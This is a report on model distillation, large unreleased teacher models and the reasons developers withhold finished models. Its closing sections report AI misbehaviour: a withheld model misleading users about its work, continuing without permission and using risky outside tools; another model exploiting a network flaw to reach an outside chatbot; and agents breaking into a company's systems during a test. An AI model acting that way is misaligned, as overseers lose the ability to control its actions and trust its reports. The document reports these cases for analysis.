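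Distillation can help a student model learn from less text, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of that size can learn. With unlimited data, the predicted loss is the same whether the student has an ideal teacher or is trained ordinarily. With limited data, a perfect teacher helps, but only so much. According to Apple's formula for ordinary training, a 17-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Llama 4 data mixture, could at most match an ordinary 24-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the figure is 30 billion. By either estimate, no teacher could bring the smaller model's pretraining loss down to that of a model ten times its size.

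### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues explain the capacity gap with a simplified mathematical model. Teacher and student both approximate a function by adding up simpler component functions. The teacher can use the first m components and the student only the first n, and the overall size of each model's coefficients is capped. While m is smaller than n, adding components to the teacher helps both models. Beyond that point, the teacher uses part of its capped coefficient size for components the student doesn't have. The teacher's total error keeps falling, but the teacher represents the shared components less accurately, and the student copies those inaccuracies.

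The same pattern appeared in small neural networks trained on an artificial task with easy and hard cases. A student improved and then got worse as its teacher grew. It also got worse when a teacher of fixed size trained for too long, so the gap depends on more than the number of parameters. In the language models, the student had the most trouble matching the teacher where the teacher was most confident.

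Lu and Liu found a capacity gap too, but their results undermine the idea that only the teacher's loss matters. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens each, then used each teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on held-out text from the training source, at least when the teacher's signal had a high weight, but it didn't predict improvement on other kinds of text or on benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens had the lowest loss, but it improved the student's average benchmark score by only 2.8%. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, improved it by 4.3%.

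Weak teachers also helped. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, both fewer than the student had, raised the student's benchmark average by 1.3%. A teacher with the same size and training data as the student, but a different random seed, raised it by 1.5%.

The smallest of these gains may be noise. Lu and Liu tried six mixing weights for each teacher and reported the best result, which makes distillation look slightly better than it is. In their ordinary training runs, two 3.8-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed averaged 42.9% and 42.2% on the benchmarks, a relative difference of 1.7%. The improvements on unfamiliar text are larger, up to 8.9%, and form a more regular pattern.

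A developer with a very large teacher can work around the capacity gap by stopping the teacher's training early or by distilling through models of intermediate size, two methods Busbridge and colleagues mention from earlier research. Training the student longer should also help, since under Apple's law a student with more parameters or more data learns best from a stronger teacher.

### Who pays for the teacher?

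Whether distillation saves compute depends on which of the teacher's costs the developer counts. With the same approximations for compute as before, the full bill for one student is:

total compute = 6 × N_student × D_student + 2 × N_teacher × D_student + 6 × N_teacher × D_teacher

The first term is for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's training text, and the third is for training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues consider four cases, in which the developer counts neither of the teacher's terms, only the second term, only the third, or both.

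If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student, even when the developer counts the compute used to run the teacher. Above that budget, ordinary training matches distillation if the developer has chosen exactly the right teacher and beats it otherwise. If the developer has to train the teacher for a single student, ordinary training is better at every budget, though the difference vanishes at very large ones.

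At low compute budgets, a 10-billion-parameter student reached a loss of 2.2 with about half the compute of ordinary training, and a 500-million-parameter student reached 2.4 with about three quarters. An appendix lists both savings under the case that counts all the teacher's compute. This contradicts the main result, so they probably apply to a case where the teacher already exists. The first saving also comes from a very undertrained model. By Apple's formula, a 10-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 19 billion tokens, or two per parameter.

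Suppose, generously, that distillation halves the compute for a commercial model as well. A developer wants a model with 20 billion parameters. Ordinary training on 30 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and distillation reaches the same quality on 15 trillion tokens, with 1.8 × 10²⁴ for the student itself. The teacher has 200 billion parameters and also trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 18 × 10²⁴. Running it once over the student's text takes another 6 × 10²⁴. If several students of this size train on the same text, they can share the saved probabilities. The cost per student, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, is then:

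| Costs counted | One student | Five students | Twenty students | Students needed to beat ordinary training (3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Also running the teacher | 7.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Also training the teacher, but not running it | 19.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11 |
| All three | 25.8 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 14 |

Running a teacher ten times the student's size takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. This is why codistillation is attractive, since it provides the teacher's probabilities without extra compute, and why Apple's law favours small, overtrained teachers when the developer's compute budget includes running them. When the budget covers training and running the teacher as well as training a single student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

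A developer would therefore rarely train a giant teacher just to release one small model. The teacher makes sense if it is also a product, if employees use it, if it teaches several smaller models, or if the developer has already trained it and decided not to sell it. In the last case the training money is already spent, and distillation can recover some value from a disappointing model. The existence of a large teacher behind a released model is thus only weak evidence that the teacher was a success.

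An extremely popular small model could be an exception if the developer has run out of text. In the best case above, a teacher lets a 17-billion-parameter model replace one with 24 billion, which saves 14 billion FLOP per token served. At 40 trillion tokens a day, the volume Fireworks was handling in August 2026, the saving is 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day. Training a 200-billion-parameter teacher on 30 trillion tokens and running it over the student's text takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the savings would equal the compute spent on the teacher in about three months. But this assumes a perfect teacher and enormous traffic for a single model.

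### Do these results hold for frontier models?

Google's tests for its open Gemma models are closer to commercial practice than Apple's, though the models are still small. *Gemma 2* (2024) compares two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The version trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the version distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7. Google chose a teacher of that size to approximate the ratio in its planned distillation of a 27-billion-parameter model into a 9-billion-parameter one.

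This is a large improvement for the same amount of text, but the distilled version used more than twice as much compute as the version trained from scratch, even without counting the teacher's training. Training the student takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and running the teacher over the text takes another 7 × 10²¹. With the same total compute, the version trained from scratch could have been trained on over a trillion tokens, which would presumably have closed some of the gap.

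Busbridge and colleagues cite mixed results from distillation in pretraining. They list the Gemma and Gemini models, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models as cases where it beat ordinary training, but also cite a 2024 study of small models in which it did worse.

Apple's experiments are far from frontier scale. Training a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 512 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Training Meta's Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,300 times as much. Extrapolated to a 17-billion-parameter student trained on 30 trillion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 1.754 with the best possible teacher and 1.757 without one. Taken literally, this prediction implies that distillation in pretraining is almost useless for a heavily overtrained model, but the difference in loss is much smaller than the law's error.

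Meta used it anyway, and there are reasons not to take the extrapolation literally. The law describes conventional models, while Maverick is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. Its measure of success is loss on web text, and Lu and Liu found that distillation helps more with unfamiliar text than with text like the training data. Apple's models also performed close to chance on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about how well reasoning ability transfers. Two general findings seem more likely to hold at frontier scale than any particular threshold: a teacher is worthwhile only if somebody else bears its cost, and its advantage shrinks with more data.

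Using a teacher is much cheaper in post-training than in pretraining because the student needs far less text. If the 200-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, it uses about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute for the 20-billion-parameter student's ordinary pretraining. Generation uses chips inefficiently, but even at fifty times the cost per operation, it would add only about 6% to the cost of that pretraining. A company that already has a strong internal model can afford to do this for every small model it releases. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to teacher-written text, but they did not test this.

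## Which large teacher models have developers confirmed?

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest confirmed case of a very large teacher that the public never got to use. Most other developers that acknowledge distillation either made the teacher available too or did not name it. To fully confirm such a case, a developer would have to state that the teacher existed, was larger than the student, and was unavailable to customers when the student came out. Developers often state only some of this.

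### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025, the day it released Scout and Maverick. Meta said Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, 16 experts and nearly two trillion parameters in total. Behemoth has about 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick and about five times as many in total.

Codistillation covered most of Maverick's pretraining text. Engineers ran Behemoth separately over new data they added to Maverick's training. The weight on the teacher's probabilities changed during training. Running Behemoth takes 576 billion FLOP per token (2 × 288 billion), while training Maverick takes 102 billion (6 × 17 billion). If Meta had run a finished Behemoth over all of Maverick's text, this would have taken more than five times as much compute as training Maverick.

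Behemoth's role in training Scout is less clear. In the summary of its announcement, Meta credited distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both Scout and Maverick, but its technical description of codistillation covers only Maverick.

Meta reported that codistillation from Behemoth substantially improved Maverick's quality but gave no scores for a Maverick trained without a teacher. Scout's scores are a poor substitute. Meta reported that the base version of Maverick scored 62.9 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and the base version of Scout scored 58.2. The two models have the same number of active parameters, but Maverick has nearly four times as many in total, which could explain the difference even if codistillation had no effect.

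Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests, including MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), but it limited its broader claim of state-of-the-art performance to "non-reasoning models". According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the early version of Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, about an eighth of Behemoth's. Even on Meta's numbers, Behemoth's size did not make up for its lack of the reasoning training that those three models had.

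Meta's scores for the Llama 4 family also deserve some suspicion. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, as later admitting that the results "were fudged a little bit". Meta had tuned versions of its models for prominent benchmarks and then released different ones. Outsiders could discover this for Maverick by testing the released model, but they had no released version of Behemoth to test.

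### Behemoth's training compute

A simple estimate of Behemoth's training compute is 6 × 288 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parameter count comes from Meta, but the token count is an assumption. Meta said its overall data mixture had "more than 30 trillion tokens" in a paragraph that also describes Behemoth's hardware. It did not say how many tokens Behemoth processed, and Behemoth was still training at the time.

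The figures for the released models are firmer. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's model card as giving about 40 trillion pretraining tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Microsoft's catalogue page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, has the same numbers. They correspond to about 2,350 and 1,290 tokens per active parameter, and to 4.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scout therefore took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick, though it has fewer total parameters.

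Dividing 5.2 × 10²⁵ by 2.2 × 10²⁴ gives a ratio of about 23 between Behemoth and Maverick. The ratio depends heavily on Behemoth's unknown token count:

| Tokens assumed for Behemoth | Reason for the assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Maverick's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 trillion | Half of Maverick's data | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| 22 trillion | All of Maverick's data | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 17 |
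| 30 trillion | One pass over the stated mixture | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 23 |
| 40 trillion | As many tokens as Scout | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 31 |

The first row is close to a minimum, because Meta wrote that codistillation covered the majority of the student's training data. The other rows are plausible. Whichever row is right, Behemoth took several times as much compute as Scout and Maverick combined, and at least three times as much.

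A rough check against Meta's hardware figures suggests that the published token counts for the smaller models, Scout and Maverick, are right. The model card gives 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Combined with the token counts, these figures imply that each chip performed about 230 trillion useful operations per second for Scout and 260 trillion for Maverick. Meta reported a broadly similar rate for Behemoth, 390 trillion per chip, using a lower-precision number format and about 32,000 chips.

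A training run of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 37 million GPU-hours at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 48 days on 32,000 GPUs without interruptions. The model card lists a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours, which is exactly the sum for Scout and Maverick, so it excludes the teacher.

### Why Meta never released Behemoth

Meta seems to have built Behemoth as a product as well as a teacher. In April 2025 it wrote that it was "not yet" releasing the model because training was still under way. It also said that, to turn Behemoth into a usable assistant, its engineers had discarded 95% of the example answers they had for fine-tuning, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuilt their reinforcement-learning software to handle two trillion parameters. Teaching Maverick would not have required most of this work, because Maverick learned from Behemoth during pretraining.

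Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of May 2025, says Meta first aimed to release Behemoth at its developer conference in April, then in June, then in "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some people at Meta doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* adds that some developers feared it would perform worse in practice than Meta had publicly claimed. Meta didn't comment, and Fortune (2025) noted that the company had never publicly committed to a date.

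In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of poor internal performance. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, a summary of that story, says teams stopped running new tests on Behemoth after Meta announced its new superintelligence lab. The lab's leaders, including new chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. By August, Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and started from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), which summarizes another Times report.

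In a vaguer public response, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would keep releasing leading open models but had not released everything it had developed in the past, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Meta released no new flagship language model, including Behemoth, for a year after the Llama 4 launch of April 2025, as Williams notes. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page still offered only Scout and Maverick.

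The many reports of Behemoth's troubles trace back to two newspapers, which cited unnamed sources. The central claim, that Meta gave up on the model, fits everything the company has done since. The reason is less certain. A new management team with a new plan might have dropped the model even if it had performed reasonably well, and the sources may have had their own views about who was to blame.

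If Behemoth did disappoint, the cause may have been problems with the whole family's data or training methods rather than Behemoth's size, because Scout and Maverick also did badly on independent tests. Lu and Liu's results with weak teachers suggest that a disappointing product can still be a useful teacher. Behemoth shows that a developer put tens of times a released model's compute into an unreleased teacher, but it is poor evidence that the public was missing a much better model.

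### Meta's later models

Meta's next confirmed teacher was already on sale when the company released its student, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, describes it in the launch post *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) as "distilled from Muse to 30B parameters". NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* identifies the teacher more precisely as Muse Spark, a commercial model Meta released in April.

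Customers could use Muse Spark only through Meta's API (Raschka, *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*), so they could test the teacher but not count its parameters. Muse Spark is almost certainly larger than Muse Glimmer, since nobody would normally describe distillation "to" 30 billion parameters if the teacher had fewer, but the ratio of their sizes is unknown. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta also promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, which would let outsiders count that version's parameters.

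In October 2026, Meta launched two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) describes Full as the more capable of the two. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its general API but restricts Full to subscribers of Muse Code, its programming product. The article doesn't mention distillation or the models' sizes. Until Meta explains how the models differ, they are evidence of a gap in capability and access but not of a teacher and student, since Full could equally be the same model with more thinking time.

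### Google's Flash models

Google has confirmed using distillation in several generations of models but has disclosed little about the teachers. Its main commercial lines are Pro and the cheaper, faster Flash. Google states in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that models of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as the Gemini 1.5 series did. To save storage, engineers kept only k entries of the teacher's probability distribution at each position, much as Apple's team did in its experiments with truncated probabilities. Google judged the extra storage and data traffic worthwhile because distillation significantly improved the smaller models.

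The passage does not name the teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the obvious candidate, because it belongs to the same generation and Google describes the distilled models as the smaller ones in the series. But the description would also fit a larger model that Google never sold, and Google does not publish parameter counts for Pro or the distilled models.

Google was clearest about a Flash model's teacher in the previous generation. In its Gemini 1.5 report, it identified the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher of 1.5 Flash. Developers already had access to 1.5 Pro when Flash came out in May 2024.

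The lack of a public Ultra model in Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 generations is very weak evidence that Google kept a larger teacher model private, though some people suspect it did. Gemini 1.0, announced in December 2023, came in three sizes, which from largest to smallest were Ultra, Pro and Nano, the version for phones. Google distilled Nano from larger Gemini models and released Ultra to paying subscribers about two months after Pro. Google may have trained Ultra-size models in the 1.5 and 2.5 generations and used them only as teachers. But product names don't specify parameter counts, so nobody outside Google can even tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

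Google's descriptions of its Gemini 3 models are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and less capable than it, but doesn't mention distillation. "Based on" could mean that engineers trained Flash on Pro's outputs, cut Pro down to a smaller model, or reused its design and data. The card applies the same phrase separately to the architecture and the training dataset, so the phrase may mean little more than shared methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* also describes that model as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

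Later Flash models are mostly based on earlier Flash models. Gemini 3.5 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026), and 3.8 Flash is based on 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026). Neither the 3.7 card nor the 3.8 card mentions a teacher.

United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google would not release Gemini 3.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, although the Flash line had continued to 3.8. The model cards don't identify 3.5 Pro as a source for the later Flash models, and Google has offered other explanations for their progress. Gemini 3.5 Pro is still a plausible undisclosed teacher, since Google could have used it to generate training examples.

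On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, the score rose from 48.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 65.3% for 3.7 Flash. Google charged the same price for both and attributed the gain to algorithmic improvements in the model's reasoning. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google attributes 3.8 Flash's progress to demanding cybersecurity training and long-running automated loops that evaluate and refine the models. A larger internal model could be part of those loops, but Google's explanation doesn't require one.

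Google warns that Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash know about events up to March 2026 in some fields but only up to January 2025 in others, the same limit as the rest of the Gemini 3 family. We would expect this if Google had continued training an older base model, so a completely new pretraining run under a new teacher is less likely. It is little evidence for or against distillation in post-training, because a student can learn to reason from a teacher's worked solutions without learning much about recent events.

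### Google's Gemma models

Google has released a likely teacher for one of its downloadable Gemma models. It planned to use a 27-billion-parameter teacher for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and it released a Gemma 2 of that larger size alongside the smaller model. The training section of the paper *Gemma 2* refers only to "a large model used as a teacher".

Running the 27-billion-parameter teacher takes 2 × 27 = 54 billion FLOP per token, and training the 9-billion-parameter student takes 6 × 9 = 54 billion. Using the teacher therefore doubled the compute for the student's run, not counting the teacher's own training. That is a moderate amount of extra compute for a company that wanted to release the larger model anyway, and it didn't require a teacher on Behemoth's scale.

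Gemma 3, from 2025, more strongly suggests an unreleased teacher. Google used distillation to train every model in that family, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The largest model's teacher must have come from outside the released set, unless it was no larger than its student. Google could have used a commercial Gemini model already available to customers, so the case doesn't establish that the teacher was secret.

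### Amazon and Apple

Amazon announced its Nova family in December 2024 and released the three smaller models, Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, immediately. It said that Nova Premier, the most capable, was still in training, and described it as the best teacher for distilling custom models. Premier went on sale at the end of April 2025.

Amazon offered customers a service in which Premier would generate answers and a cheaper Nova model would learn from them. That doesn't establish that Amazon had already used Premier to train the Micro, Lite and Pro models on sale since December, even though Premier's delay resembles Behemoth's. Amazon also didn't disclose the models' parameter counts, so outsiders can only infer from the price and description that Premier is the largest.

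Apple has described a much more modest unreleased teacher, which had more parameters than its student but was not a giant model. For the 2025 version of its on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, Apple first trained the small model, then expanded a copy into a mixture of 64 experts to serve as the teacher. Apple estimated that this cut the cost of training the teacher by 90% compared with training a large conventional model from scratch.

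### Teachers that anyone can download

Several developers have released both teacher and student. Before Behemoth, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 together with models of 70 and 8 billion parameters, and said it had used the largest to improve the post-training of the other two. The model's licence also let other developers use its output to improve their own models. In April 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released all its Qwen3 models for download, including the two largest, which it had used as teachers for the smaller ones.

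DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 with six student models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all built on existing Qwen and Llama models. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which takes about 74 billion FLOP. The largest student uses all its parameters for each token and takes about 140 billion FLOP. R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as this student but needs only about half the computation per token, so calling a teacher "larger" can leave unclear which model needs more computation to run.

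These releases also weaken the assumption that developers must hide a teacher model to sell or publish its student. Releasing Llama 3.1 405B, R1 and the large Qwen models made distillation easier for competitors, but their developers evidently thought the benefits outweighed this drawback.

In the table below, "stated" means the developer said so publicly, and "inferred" means the conclusion rests on indirect evidence. For Muse Glimmer, the statement comes from Meta's distribution partners.

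| Student | Teacher | Evidence of teaching | Evidence that the teacher is larger | Public access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | Stated, with method | Stated: 288 billion active parameters against 17 billion | Never released; unnamed sources report that Meta abandoned it |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Behemoth | Stated in general terms | Stated: 288 billion active parameters against 17 billion | Never released |
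| Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Stated by Hugging Face and NVIDIA | Inferred | Available through Meta's API before the student |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Stated | Stated, without parameter counts | Available before the student |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller | Not named | Stated | Inferred | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Possibly Gemini 3 Pro | Inferred from "based on" | Inferred | Gemini 3 Pro was available before the student |
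| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None named | None | None | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | Probably Gemma 2 27B | Stated; identity inferred from the planned setup | Stated sizes | Released together |
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | Possibly Nova Premier | Stated only for customers' custom models | Inferred | Released nearly five months later |
| Apple's on-device model (2025) | Expanded copy with 64 experts | Stated, with method | Stated for total parameters | Not offered as a product |
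| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Stated, for post-training | Stated | Released together |
| DeepSeek-R1's six students | DeepSeek-R1 | Stated | Stated for total parameters; fewer active than the largest student | Released together |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | The two largest Qwen3 models | Stated | Stated | Released together |

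## Why are finished models held back, and for how long?

Some large models reach customers late only because they are still in training, as Nova Premier was when Amazon released its smaller models. Developers also hold back finished models they could release. They have publicly blamed a shortage of chips, dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour in tests. Weak results and fear of copying probably play a part too, but there is less evidence for them. The reason matters to the scaling dispute because a model that a company can't afford to serve may well be large, while one held back for misleading its users could be any size.

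### Scarce chips

The best evidence that running costs keep good models inside a company is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2025. He told ten journalists at an on-the-record dinner that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). But GPT-5 had come out the week before to a large backlash, which gave Altman an obvious reason to suggest that OpenAI had something better in reserve. Platformer's writer, who was at the dinner and described it in *My dinner with Altman*, thought the company was doing damage control.

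The claim is still plausible. Suppose a company's chips are fully occupied and a better model needs ten times as much computation per answer. If the company moves 5% of requests to that model, its total load becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times what it was, so it needs 45% more chips. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as also saying at the dinner that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference and that inference was profitable. If so, OpenAI was short of chips rather than losing money on each answer.

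Altman said "better", which doesn't have to mean larger. A model can need ten times the computation because it has ten times as many active parameters or because it generates ten times as many tokens before answering. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that an experimental reasoning model had achieved a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad, and that model may have been one of those he meant.

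A chip shortage also explains a limited or expensive release better than it explains no release at all, since a company can ration a model by price. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. When OpenAI rolled out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it left out users of its free tier and cheapest paid plan, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

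### Weak results

Customers will pay more for a larger model only if it is noticeably better than the smaller one, so a developer may decide not to sell a model that improves too little. Meta's Behemoth is the clearest example, though the claim that it was held back for this reason comes from unnamed sources.

Developers have probably held back other models that nobody outside has heard of. A chief executive can comfortably tell reporters that his company lacks the chips to release its best models, but has little to gain from announcing that an expensive training run produced a mediocre one. Disappointing research findings can stay private too. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders suggest that OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough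 for massive gains. Strong models are therefore probably overrepresented among the publicly explained cases.

### Claude Mythos Preview and dangerous capabilities

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, which can help defenders find flaws but can also help attackers exploit them. According to Buck and Anders, staff had the model about a month before the company published its evaluation results in April 2026. That month, Anthropic gave access to selected technology and cybersecurity companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. In one of Anthropic's later tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows.

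Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on weaker models before releasing anything as capable as Mythos. The week after it announced Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests. Anthropic said at launch that Opus 4.7 was less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, and that it had experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability in particular. Hacking scores are therefore a poor guide to the effect of size, because part of any difference between the two models may be deliberate.

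On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. This was about two months after partners got Mythos Preview and three months after staff did. Fable 5 is a later model, so the public still didn't get Mythos Preview itself. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had set the safeguards conservatively and they would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work. General access lasted three days before the suspension under the US export control directive.

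Some people suspected that a chip shortage was behind Anthropic's decisions that spring. Users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some guessed that Anthropic was moving computing power to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reports that the company denied making any changes for that purpose. The denial was about Opus 4.6, so limited capacity could still have made a limited release of Mythos Preview convenient.

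In June, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. The two share one underlying model and should cost about the same to run, so limited capacity can't explain the decision. Anthropic had also followed the plan it published in April, which makes its stated reason more credible. It described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained, so bad behaviour in tests wasn't the reason for holding it back.

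OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, but only for weeks. OpenAI classified Astra's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It said that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert assessment, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. The rollout began on 3 September, and OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

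The concern about Astra slowed its training as well as its release. OpenAI reasoned that a model with these skills could cause harm during development without being told to. After agents built on other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Such a pause delays a model's completion, so it isn't counted in the time between completion and release.

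### GPT-6.1 Astra and failed alignment tests

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a model because of its results on alignment tests. These tests measure what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it stays within the permissions a user has given it, while capability tests measure what it can do.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and to build it into ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex. On 28 September it announced that it had dropped the launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that OpenAI announced the decision publicly, so the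 case doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and showed less "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued without asking, or used outside tools and services when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting limits and continuing to work when a task gets hard. The improvement and the failure may well have had the same cause, since training a model not to give up could also teach it to ignore restrictions.

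This decision was separate from OpenAI's decision earlier that month to suspend training of its most powerful models. The company did so because one of them had exploited a flaw in its network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. That model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

OpenAI gave no indication that GPT-6.1 Astra was larger than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's name and planned launch date suggest an update, and post-training shapes behaviour such as honesty about completed work. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the withheld model's base model (the product of pretraining) in future GPT-6 models, so customers may end up with much the same underlying model after different post-training. The case shows a gap in time and access, but it is almost no evidence that OpenAI's internal models are larger than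 those it releases.

OpenAI soon released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Digital Trends reported came close to Astra's performance at roughly one-fifth of the price. In a test of whether models try to get around warnings, GPT-6.1 Sol did so 23.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 17.4% for Astra (presumably GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale, rather than the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra). OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model that behaved worse than its flagship on this test, provided it was a clear improvement on its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was worse than its predecessor on the behaviour that Jain described.

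OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then the company had cut off the models' internet access and resumed the suspended training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the company's model for customers' hardest projects.

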